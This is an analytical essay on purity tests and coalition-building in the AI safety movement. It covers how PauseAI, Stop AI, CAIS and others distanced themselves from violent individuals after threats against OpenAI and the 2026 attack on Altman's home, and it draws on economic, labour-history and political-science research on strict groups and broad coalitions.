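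People who follow the movement closely can therefore tell the two groups apart, but others have more trouble. The names are similar, Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and in February 2024 PauseAI US organised a protest outside OpenAI with Kirchner, who was then campaigning under the name "No AGI". Even Transformer, which covers these groups regularly, had to update its guide to clarify that not all of them oppose every form of AI. Fortune's headline for Goldman's article called both "anti-AI groups", a label PauseAI rejects.

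### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The dispute at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was about words. CAIS had hired John Sherman to reach ordinary people, and it evidently wanted someone blunt. Its *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* presented him as the organization's national spokesperson and included his warning that extinction would mean "everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

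CAIS and Sherman parted ways a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the remark about burning down AI labs had surfaced in podcast clips. CAIS said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman regretted the wording and explained that it was meant as a prediction that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the risk.

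People in the movement disagreed about whether CAIS was right to dismiss Sherman. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named dirk argued that CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign and made the campaigners look as if they had a point. One commenter guessed that CAIS wanted to keep the respectable image that large donors expect, but thought the dismissal was probably a mistake. Another thought someone should be saying what Sherman had said, but perhaps at an organisation that did not need allies to pass laws. A third, more concerned with safety than reputation, argued that public speakers have to consider the most disturbed person in the audience as well as the typical one.

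The dismissal probably made CAIS easier to defend after the violence that followed, but it didn't remove Sherman from the movement. By late November 2025 Sherman had launched a new organisation to tell the public about extinction risk. Critics could also still use old recordings. In April 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, brought up a 2024 documentary in which Sherman interviews Elmore. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence in the film but is "raising the stakes about doom".

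### The threat to OpenAI in November 2025

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices because it believed that a man previously associated with Stop AI had expressed interest in harming employees. WIRED reported that police had received a call that morning about a man allegedly making threats near one of the offices.

Stop AI identified the former member as Kirchner. It alleged that earlier in the week he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, denied him access to the funds, and warned the police and the security teams of the major AI companies. City Journal cautioned that it was unclear whether the man in the emergency call was Kirchner. In April 2026, Goldman reported that Kirchner was still missing.

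Here the radical group itself did the distancing. Stop AI backed up its words by reporting Kirchner, its own co-founder, to the police and to the companies it was protesting against, which few organisations would do. But it weakened the effect by adding a personal message to him, which said he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from and ended "We WILL win." One forum commenter thought this was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear an attack.

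PauseAI US responded with its own statement, condemning threats and saying it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Some critics still saw the case as a problem with the movement's whole message. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* used "doomer", a common insult for people who predict an AI catastrophe. If the rhetoric is to blame, it hardly matters which organisation someone belonged to, because nearly all of the movement's organisations warn of extinction.

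### The attack on Altman's home in April 2026

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged him with attempted murder. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors also alleged he had tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters.

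Journalists soon found that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the suspect's connection to the group. He had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role and attended no events, and PauseAI banned him after the attack. The group also admitted that one of its moderators had begun to delete his messages, as usually happens with a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. The deletions could have looked bad if others had discovered them first.

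The messages were still awkward for PauseAI. In one from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said that he had also joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After a firm yes, he stopped posting there.

Groups that have never organised street protests also condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day.

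### What the condemnations changed

It is hard to say how these statements affected anyone's influence. No published survey seems to have compared support for PauseAI before and after the attack, and no legislator is known to have cancelled a meeting or changed a vote because of it. Most clearly, the campaign lost time and attention. Elmore was on the way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, and told Goldman that the work now alternated with questions about "this horrible event".

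The effect is harder to guess because many people outside the movement were amused or even pleased by the attack. Transformer collected social media posts that praised the attacker or asked where to contribute to bail, some from accounts with full names. Such posts come from an unrepresentative minority, but they suggest the loss from assimilation may be small among people who already hate AI companies. It is likely to be much larger among officials, donors and company staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. Gamson's view of exclusion as public communication applies here, since the condemnations were useful mainly for reaching people who decide who gets a meeting.

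PauseAI could at least point to rules it had enforced for two years. It had turned away Kirchner and Reichstadter when doing so had no obvious public benefit, which makes its opposition to law-breaking more credible than a statement written on the day of an attack. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that groups that want to destroy technology violently are clearly distinct from groups that want to regulate or pause it, but that the two are "easy to conflate."

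News coverage continued to mix them together. In July 2026, *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) described a display of body bags that two groups, Tesla Takedown and Stop the Money Pipeline, had reportedly set up to protest against OpenAI's work with the Department of Defense. The article explained that the display was a protest and not a threat, but the headline put the body bags next to executives who "Increasingly Fear for Their Lives". A reader who saw only the headline could not have known that AI safety groups had nothing to do with the protest.

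Companies may also put all activists in one category. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported on a system to monitor anti-AI activism in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. A company has good reason to watch for threats after a firebombing. But if its security staff do not separate lawful groups from dangerous individuals, the lawful groups get little credit from the company for their restraint.

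### The backlash of September 2026

Opponents can also tie moderates to an unpopular group when nobody has been violent. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He said the companies were not developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares would have vested so that nobody could say he gained from a higher valuation. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

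Attacks on AI safety advocates began almost immediately after a researcher resigned from a company and gave up shares, even though such a critic is far from the radical flank. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to gather more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. Johnston sorted these accounts' posts into nine lines of attack. Some accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These arguments were not new, but each became much more frequent straight after the resignation and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of pacing AI development.

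Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected to the industry or the White House, including Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, and All-In, a podcast with ties to the White House. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

The analysis supports the conclusion that many of the loudest voices had a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation, and that readers of their posts would often not have known this. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because accounts also post at the same time when they react to the same news. Johnston searched for accounts promoting the narrative, so the sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people with such interests. Johnston, who clearly sympathises with the people under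 attack, acknowledges that some heavy posters had no known industry ties, and that a few were on the left and regard safety fears as industry hype.

In the model's terms, these accounts were trying to raise *s*. They wanted people who heard Coxon's warning to think of effective altruism, the left or a rich donor, and to judge the warning by that association. Condemning violence does not answer this charge, because the charge has nothing to do with violence. The safety advocates could disown effective altruism instead, but many of them came from it and still depend on its money.

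Johnston thinks the effort is working "in many ways", and the posts from the White House are some evidence of that. The resignation also had effects in the other direction. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's prominence in the public's mind had risen more in one week than in the whole previous year, and many lawmakers called for regulation. The warning clearly spread despite the attacks, but two and a half weeks of posts are not enough to show whether the attacks made Republican legislators less willing to act on it.

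### The case for following the money

Opponents of the movement have a fair reason to examine who funds it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on building influence from within institutions, and people they supported took jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A legislator who hears the same warning from a researcher, a think tank and a former official may mistake it for three independent opinions when the same few donors have funded all three.

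Money now also helps to create the appearance of public interest. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that had 1.8 million views. Such figures show how many people a campaign paid to reach, but they are weak evidence of how many were already worried. Buying an advertisement is not improper, and industry groups do it too.

Some people inside the field share this unease. Transformer quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who thought that outsiders would struggle to trust the movement's stated motives when acting on them so often has the same results as deliberately seeking power. The METR researcher Daniel Filan compared the field to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Critics of AI companies make a similar point when Amodei or Altman supports slower development, since rules that slow everyone down can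 protect the leading companies.

None of this shows whether advanced AI is dangerous, since a claim funded by a donor or a rebuttal funded by a company can still be true. Scrutiny is most useful when people check whether supposedly separate voices are separate, and apply the same check to both sides. Johnston takes a similar view, that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism", including the industry groups that make the accusation.

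### Can moderates prove that they are separate?

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which Leicht wrote in 2025, before the threat to OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home, also emphasises shared funding. Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates if the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct, but doubts that AI safety organisations can ever be distinct enough. Leicht argues that most people know little about the field, so a visible protest would shape their view of all of it. Opponents would then blame the policy institutes for every mistake the protesters made, and could easily prove the link by pointing to common funders. Leicht cites the damage that AI safety suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor whose company collapsed.

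Leicht adds that funders could spoil support that already exists. Senators rejected the federal moratorium partly because they believed that ordinary voters opposed it. If supporters of the moratorium had been able to show that safety donors had built up this opposition, they could have dismissed it as "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. Senior officials were already watching where safety money went. Leicht therefore wants funders to dissociate themselves from movement-building and support narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. (Leicht also fears that other causes would take over a popular movement.)

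Some of the evidence since then favours Leicht. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, so its reputation depends partly on what PauseAI's members do. PauseAI US says it doesn't work with Stop AI, but Elmore and Soares both spoke at Stop the AI Race, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco in which Stop AI also took part. An opponent could use that protest to connect a respectable donor to a group known for blocking doors. There is no sign that the donor paid for any law-breaking, but an opponent could raise *s* without showing that it did.

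The Austrian experiment shows that people reward a moderate group for rejecting radicals when they have only the group's statement to judge by. It does not settle whether Leicht's claim is right. Researchers could test that claim fairly easily by telling some participants that the same foundation funds both groups and measuring how much of the gain remains. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect shared funding to weaken the effect of a condemnation, but not to assume that it eliminates the effect.

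Leicht's remedy looks less convincing after the backlash of September 2026. A company researcher, exactly the kind of expert whose credibility Leicht wants to protect, triggered it, and the criticisms Johnston describes were about effective altruism, the left, METR and legal liability, not protesters. Leicht might answer that a popular movement gives opponents extra material, and the reactions to the attack on Altman's home support this. But policy institutes that had avoided PauseAI entirely would still have faced most of the criticisms.

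Defenders of a popular movement also say it makes violence less likely. PauseAI argues that without peaceful organisations, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising mattered even more after the attack, "to give people something other than violence to do". Lubrano thinks that ignoring such groups breeds resentment, and notes that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

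Transformer supports this view by comparing warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. Decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not led to the violence against oil executives one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. This is a good reason to doubt the strongest version of Weiss-Blatt's criticism, that talk of imminent extinction predictably drives young and anxious followers to extremes. But the comparison is imperfect, because some AI campaigners say everyone could die within a few years, which climate scientists rarely say.

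The two claims are compatible. A frightening message could push a handful of people towards violence while organised campaigns hold many others back, and only the first group would appear in the news. The known cases show that contact with a nonviolent group is not enough to hold everyone back. Kirchner had helped to lead such a group. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had joined the forums of two, where moderators warned him, as critics would want. At Stop AI, the warning kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also ended the group's contact with him several months before the attack.

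## What purity tests do inside a movement

A movement's rules about whom to work with also affect who joins, how hard members work and what they are willing to tell each other. Economists have a good explanation of why demanding rules can make a group stronger. But they developed it for groups that mostly serve their own members, whereas the AI safety movement has to persuade people who will never join it.

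### Why strict groups can be strong

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone tries to explain why some religious groups thrive while imposing strange and apparently wasteful rules on their members. He treats such a group as a club whose members produce something together. As in a choir, what each person gets out of it depends on how much the others put in. Someone who contributes little can still enjoy the result, but makes it worse for everyone else by lowering the average contribution.

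Iannaccone and Berman argue in *Religious extremism* that a demanding rule reduces this free-riding in two ways. It puts off half-hearted people, and it makes life outside the group less attractive, so those who remain put more into the group. If a church bans dances, films and drinking, its own social evening becomes "the highlight of the week". Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes Iannaccone as saying that potential members must choose to "participate fully or not at all."

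An invented example makes the logic easier to follow. A campaign group has 100 members. Fifty give 10 hours a month and fifty give 2, so the mean is 6. Suppose that belonging is worth as much to each member as the mean number of hours, after allowing for their own time. The group then adopts a rule that costs the first kind of member 1 and the second kind 12, in the same units. A person stays if

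*m* − *k* ≥ 0

where *m* is the mean effort of the members and *k* is what the rule costs that person. The half-committed leave, because even a mean of 10 would not make up for a cost of 12. The committed stay, and each now gets 10 − 1 = 9 from membership instead of 6. They are better off even though the rule does nothing useful in itself.

But the group's total effort falls from 600 hours to 500. To make up the loss, each remaining member would have to give 12 hours instead of 10. Iannaccone's second effect makes some increase likely, but not necessarily 20 percent. Whether the mean or the total matters more depends on the task. Fifty dedicated people may write a better technical proposal than a hundred people of mixed commitment, but a group that needs signatures or a large march has lost half its supporters. Some of those who left might also have become more committed with time.

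The example assumes that the rule is hardest on the least committed members. Now suppose that 20 of the committed members also find it intolerable, perhaps because of their jobs or because they sincerely disagree with it, so the burden on them is also 12.

| | Members | Mean hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| The rule drives out only the half-committed | 50 | 10 | 500 |
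| The rule also drives out 20 committed members | 30 | 10 | 300 |

The last two rows have the same mean. In either case, someone who attended a meeting would find a room full of dedicated people and could easily conclude that the rule had worked.

*Cooperation through unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory test of the theory. Participants divided money between a private account and a group account, and the experimenters multiplied whatever went to the group. Participants also chose what kind of group to join. In the strictest kind, each dollar they kept paid out only 55 cents. More than half of those the researchers had classified as cooperators chose to lose part of their private money this way, while non-cooperators overwhelmingly refused. Contributions averaged about 85 percent of people's money in the strictest groups, 35 percent in the moderate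 ones and 15 percent in the most lenient.

This is good evidence that a pointless cost can sort people and make them give more. Some of the increase is a response to prices, since giving money away is easier when keeping it is expensive. The groups also had no outsiders to persuade.

Iannaccone and Berman add that strict groups suit people with few opportunities elsewhere, who give up less by joining. People with good jobs and high status tend to prefer less demanding groups. This is awkward for a movement that wants to influence AI policy, because senior researchers and government officials are more useful to it than most people and also have more to lose by joining a strict group.

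The theory predicts that any large tradition will contain groups ranging from strict to lenient, with different people choosing different levels of strictness. PauseAI US can therefore require its members to support a pause without a think tank having to do the same. It would be a bigger step for either group to apply its own rule to the whole movement.

### Hostility, silence and splits

Strictness can turn members against the people most like them. In 1999, the psychologists Judith White and Ellen Langer called this "horizontal hostility" and argued that members of a minority group can be especially unfriendly towards a similar group that is closer to the mainstream. In later research with Michael Schmitt, they found that vegans judged vegetarians more harshly than vegetarians judged vegans, probably because the more moderate group blurs what makes the stricter one distinctive.

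Stop AI's attacks on Yudkowsky, who also wants to halt AI development, fit this pattern, though people can also criticise a near-ally simply because they disagree. Purity tests make hostility toward near-allies more likely because only people who want to be allies have any reason to take them. Nobody would ask an investor who thinks AI safety is nonsense to take such a test, so he cannot fail it.

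People who fear exclusion may also keep quiet. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes discovering that he had once strongly downvoted a post on the forum. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and he is now horrified by how "sycophantic" he was. Ngo was worried about relations with a company, so the pressure to conform does not come only from radicals.

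A later case concerned opinions that were mostly not about AI. According to *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the alignment research organisation Resolution offered Ngo a job in 2026 and then withdrew the offer. Its leaders worried that his public political opinions would make it harder to recruit other researchers. He had sent them a politics curriculum whose topics included racial differences in IQ and "anti-white racism", but one leader was more concerned about his social media posts. Ngo argues that such decisions make it risky for younger and poorer researchers to follow an argument wherever it leads. One commenter found some of his attitudes "very distasteful" and thought Resolution was right to worry about the effect on its staff and partners.

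Only Ngo's side of the story is public, and he credits Resolution with making the offer when it already knew he was controversial. Both concerns are reasonable, since an employer can lose good applicants by hiring someone those applicants find offensive, and can lose good ideas if its staff learn that certain subjects endanger their jobs. The second loss is harder to notice because nobody can count what people decided not to say. Leaders who hear no objections may also mistake silence for agreement and make worse decisions.

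Excluded people often start their own groups, as Stop AI's founders did. A split can be a relief to both sides and help the public tell them apart. But the two groups then compete for volunteers and donations, and the people who argued for restraint no longer have any say over those who left.

### The CIO's expulsion of its communist-led unions

The American labour movement tried exclusion on a much larger scale. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of unions, had unionised much of the car, steel and electrical industries in the 1930s and 1940s, and communists were among its most energetic organisers. In November 1949 it expelled the United Electrical Workers, one of its largest unions, and a smaller union of farm equipment workers. It expelled nine more unions in 1950, after internal hearings. By common estimates, the eleven unions had about a million members.

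The CIO's leaders had serious reasons. They argued that the officers of these unions served the Communist Party, and through it the Soviet Union, instead of their own members. American communists had opposed helping Britain against Germany while the Nazi-Soviet pact lasted, then enthusiastically supported the war once Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Many union officers hid their party membership, so workers could not know whom their officers answered to. In 1948 several of the unions had also defied CIO policy by opposing the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, and by supporting Henry Wallace's third-party campaign for president. The federation also faced a hostile Congress, which had passed the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947. The act restricted strikes and denied the protection of the federal labour board to unions whose officers would not swear that they were not communists.

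In *Left Out* (2003), the sociologists Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin examined what kind of unions the CIO had thrown out by comparing unions led by communists and their allies with the CIO's other unions. The communist-led unions tended to be more democratic, judging by their constitutions and the presence of organised opposition within them. In California, their local branches more often won contracts that limited management's power and preserved the right to strike. These unions also tended to do more for the equality of black and women workers. Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin concluded that the CIO had removed many of its best unions.

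These comparisons are observational. Militant workers may have both chosen communist leaders and won better contracts, so the leaders may deserve less credit than they appear to. The expulsions did not cause an immediate collapse, as American union membership kept growing into the mid-1950s. Nobody knows how Congress would have treated the CIO during the Korean War if it had kept its communists.

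Still, the test did a lot of damage. The CIO set up a rival electrical union, and for years the two fought over the same workers instead of recruiting new ones. The CIO's respectability didn't persuade Congress to repeal Taft-Hartley, which is still law. In the terms of the example above, the CIO's test removed committed members rather than free-riders. It also mixed a complaint about dishonesty, that leaders hid their loyalties from the membership, with a complaint about opinions, such as opposition to the Marshall Plan. At the hearings, the CIO relied heavily on opinions. It showed that a union's positions had followed the party's and inferred disloyalty from that.

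### Moderates and radicals in AI safety

Nobody in the AI safety movement can expel a wing of it, so its members argue about who deserves trust. One such argument followed *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on methods for preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. He uses "radicals" to mean people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI. "Moderates" like himself look for cheap safety measures that companies might adopt, and try to persuade them to spend slightly more on safety.

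Shlegeris argues that moderate work is better for a person's judgement because of the audience. He spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff, who know the subject well enough to notice bluffs and weak arguments, and who sometimes change his mind. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less and whose attention is hard to get. Shlegeris thinks this makes radicals careless and more likely to repeat slogans. He also likes not having to ally with activists who agree with him for unrelated reasons.

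Shlegeris acknowledges that moderates can become too friendly to companies, and that working inside one carries "substantial risks" for a person's judgement. He also says that having better habits of thought doesn't mean moderates have the right strategy. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects and could imagine working on them. He later admitted that he had written the post in about 20 minutes and should have taken longer.

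Yudkowsky replied that people become moderates by choosing beliefs that sound reasonable. He cited two reports by Open Philanthropy researchers, one that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050 and another that estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent. AI's progress since then makes the 2050 date look late. But Yudkowsky had misstated details of both reports, as he acknowledged when corrected, and one commenter pointed out that the first had given about a 25 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040. Another commenter noted that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods, which was the kind of moderation Shlegeris had defended.

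Ngo's objection was more damaging. He observed that nearly all the advantages Shlegeris listed would apply even more to a physicist, and compared the argument to looking for one's keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is easier to be rigorous about which inexpensive safeguard a company should adopt than about how to change the way governments control AI, but that doesn't make the choice of safeguard more important. Others added that company staff have a particular view of the world, so a moderate who learns from their feedback will pick up some of their blind spots. It is also hard for a moderate to think badly of staff they like and see often.

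A machine learning engineer who had given up a career to volunteer for PauseAI wrote that this description of activists did not match their experience. The volunteer cited a campaign about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, in which the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer conceded that activists find it difficult to have a real conversation with people at the leading companies. Some readers objected to the word "radical", arguing that few people would call it radical to stop a technology if everyone agreed it was about to kill them.

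The debate produced little evidence about results. When someone asked what moderate work had achieved, Shlegeris pointed to AI companies that were researching the kind of safeguards Redwood promotes and had some plans to use them. A sceptic thought the companies would probably have done this anyway. The same doubt applies to most of the achievements campaigners claim.

In the discussion, one reader defended Yudkowsky's scorn as a useful signal that others should not cooperate with bad work. Another replied that listeners often cannot tell whether scorn means that a person's ideas are worthless or that anyone who associates with that person will be punished.

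### Why some people who want a pause avoid PauseAI

Many people who would like AI development to slow down or stop do not support PauseAI. In online discussions, they have mostly objected to the quality of the group's work, not its goal. One critic objected to proposals on the group's website. These included requiring approval to train models with more than a billion parameters, a size an individual can afford to train, and banning models expected to score above 86 percent on a well-known multiple-choice test unless developers could guarantee their safety. Many models had already passed that score without doing any obvious harm. The same critic thought the group's page about risks collected every possible complaint about AI, including exaggerated ones, and that this could damage the credibility of everyone who wants a pause.

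Defenders replied that the website was out of date and that the page led readers from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. One defender, who had read a lot of research on protests, argued that the studies would have shown it if such minor flaws made protests backfire. This overstates the evidence, because hardly any studies have looked at the accuracy of a protest group's website. The argument also leaves part of the complaint unanswered, since someone may refuse to put their name to a claim they think is false even if it would do no harm.

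The defenders made a better argument when they challenged critics to name any policy from an AI company or a mainstream institute that would be enough to stop unsafe development. One person suggested SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 that would have set safety requirements for the largest models, but soon agreed that even this would not have been enough. If a pause is the only sufficient policy, people who believe in a pause have a reason to support the main group asking for one, whatever they think of the group's website.

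Another disagreement is about small protests. Sceptics worry that a few dozen people with placards make an unfamiliar cause look eccentric, and would put more effort into informing the public first. A PauseAI organiser replied that large protests nearly always grow out of small ones, though others gave counterexamples from their own experience. The group's San Francisco protests drew 25 to 40 people for a long time. The London march of November 2026 was many times bigger, which lends some support to the organisers' patience, but public worry about AI had also grown greatly by then.

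### Ngo's call for more cooperation

Ngo had earlier warned that the movement was creating opponents by the way it pursued influence. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. The last of these is a purity test, though the people who apply it would probably think of it as ordinary hiring.

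Ngo expected outsiders who distrusted those motives to resist, and he cited criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of an open-source AI movement as examples. He recommended informing the public and building institutions that prevent any group from gaining too much control. He also wanted the AI safety movement to care less about whether decision-makers already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent, because he expected competent people to see the danger as the technology improved.

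Will Aldred responded that the movement could instead get better at winning power struggles, which he accepted would be uncooperative but thought worth doing to some degree. Lukas Gloor doubted that concern and competence were so separate, since someone who still dismissed AI risk probably lacked good judgement, particularly if they worked with the technology. Ngo answered that people who take abstract ideas seriously are often bad at acting quickly in complicated situations, and vice versa. On that view, a group that selects for concern about AI will tend to be short of people with political skill.

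A later reviewer rated *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* as worthless in hindsight, because they thought any issue as prominent as AI would become polarised under the American electoral system, however politely its advocates behaved. The backlash of September 2026 can be used as evidence for either side. The critics behind it did attack effective altruism's money and influence, as Ngo had predicted, but many of them had interests that the movement could not have affected by changing its manners. Cooperation may still have value with people who have no such interests, and the movement has a chance of persuading them.

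### Testing honesty and testing positions

These disputes involve tests of position and tests of honesty. People pass a test of position if they hold a particular view, such as support for a pause. A test of honesty is about whether they say what they believe and keep their promises, so two researchers who disagree about a pause can both pass it.

Honesty tests are easier to justify than position tests. Allies rely on one another's information, so someone who misleads them does harm regardless of who turns out to be right about AI. The value of a position test depends on whether the position is right. Requiring support for a pause assumes that a pause would work and that weaker measures would not, and well-informed people who fear extinction disagree about both. A norm of honesty mainly burdens people who want to deceive, whom a movement has reason to lose, while a required position burdens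 sincere dissenters, however hard they work, as in the last row of the table.

People may also find it harder to argue their way out of honesty rules. In the comments on *What just happened?*, one reader said the movement should have followed ethics a five-year-old would understand, such as saying true things and not hiding one's views for strategic reasons. Another observed that people can always pick the principle that suits them, and that some think honesty means never lying while others think it means giving an accurate overall impression. A third answered that a rule is hard to change once a community has settled on it, whereas someone who judges each case by its likely consequences can easily persuade himself that he needs to join an AI company.

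Position tests have a different justification, which is that a campaign needs a specific demand to put to legislators, and honesty alone does not produce one. This is a good reason for PauseAI to require its own members to support a pause, but not for treating everyone else who declines to endorse one as an opponent, especially since they may object only to the details. Some tests also depend on distinctions that may be too unclear to apply. Ngo came to doubt whether anyone could separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more powerful clearly enough to decide "who to ostracize".

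People who privately favour a pause but say otherwise in public are a separate problem. If many keep quiet, legislators and colleagues will underestimate how much support the idea has. A movement can reasonably ask its members to say what they think about a pause, as long as it accepts "no" as an answer.

The two tests are easy to confuse because people infer dishonesty from positions they dislike. The CIO did this at its hearings, and Yudkowsky came close when he suggested that moderates choose their beliefs to fit in. He may be right about some of them. Better evidence of dishonesty would be someone saying one thing to friends and another to officials.

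In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI proposes a rule that falls between the two. He wants AI policy organisations to make sure their staff mention extinction risk whenever they talk to politicians, and he thinks they should not consider practical compromises until politicians have heard about the danger. This is a sensible test of honesty for an institute whose staff believe that AI could kill everyone, but it would be a test of position for someone who works on AI policy because of fraud or unemployment and thinks extinction very unlikely.

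Alfour suggests using politicians' public support for a campaign as a sign that they have been informed. One reader of *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* looked up five British MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing about AI or comments on matters such as deepfakes and data centres. Five names are too few to judge the campaign by, but the club model would predict this result. Politicians give up very little by signing a statement, so those who hardly care about the issue can sign it too.

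## Whether broad coalitions win more policy

Voting for a bill is riskier for politicians than signing a statement, because it may anger donors, party leaders or voters. Campaigners recruit unlikely partners partly to make that vote feel safer. Political scientists have tested whether this works by counting which bills advanced, which regulations changed and which lobbying campaigns got what they wanted. They call a coalition "diverse" if it unites different kinds of group, which is close to calling it "broad", meaning that its partners differ in ideology, interests and type of organisation. Broad coalitions tend to win more often, but only under some conditions, and it is hard to show that breadth is the reason.

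### Why agreement between unlike groups matters to legislators

Legislators vote on far more bills than they can study, and often don't know how their constituents would react to each one. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging how credible a coalition is instead of examining its claims. A business association and a charity usually want different things. If both support a bill, a legislator can reasonably infer that it has wide support and that voting for it is unlikely to lose them many votes. The two groups also bring different information, since the association knows what the bill would cost companies and the charity knows whom the problem hurts. Because such agreements are hard to reach, they are more convincing than support from groups that always agree.

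An invented example shows why the variety of supporters can matter more than their number. A legislator thinks a bill is as likely as not to be politically safe, and believes that any one sector is twice as likely to endorse a safe bill as an unsafe one. After *n* independent endorsements, the odds that the bill is safe are:

odds after = odds before × 2ⁿ

One endorsement raises the probability from 50% to 67%. Endorsements from three sectors that decided independently raise it to 89%. But thirty groups from a single sector that all support the bill for the same reason raise it only to 67%.

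Independence is therefore essential, and both shared funding and party loyalty can undermine it. *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (The Monkey Cage, 2009) describes research by Grossmann and Dominguez, who found that American interest groups form two party camps at elections but build more mixed alliances over legislation, where they can support the same policy for different reasons. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (2025), Grossmann discusses newer findings by Jesse Crosson that groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to help unite their party's coalition. An endorsement given as a favour to allies is much weaker evidence about a bill than an independent one.

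### Movements with one demand and many allies

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson (not the Gamson who wrote *Messages of Exclusion*) studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He measured success by whether a group's opponents accepted it as a legitimate representative and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Gamson called a group co-opted if it won acceptance but no advantages. Fuller (2005) reports in *What Works?* that 49 percent of the groups won most or all of the advantages they sought.

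*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reports that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that successful groups were less likely to have split into factions. Fuller suggests that factions spend more time fighting each other than fighting their opponents. Academics surveyed for Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) rated infighting and unclear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success.

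A coalition can have very different members and still make only one demand, so this is not necessarily an argument against broad coalitions. Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalysed Gamson's data in *The success of protest groups* and found that groups with many strong alliances tended to do better than groups fighting alone. According to Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, they found the number of alliances to be the second most important factor, after not trying to replace the opponent and ahead of avoiding factions and having specific, limited goals. However, Steedly and Foley did not measure how different the allies were.

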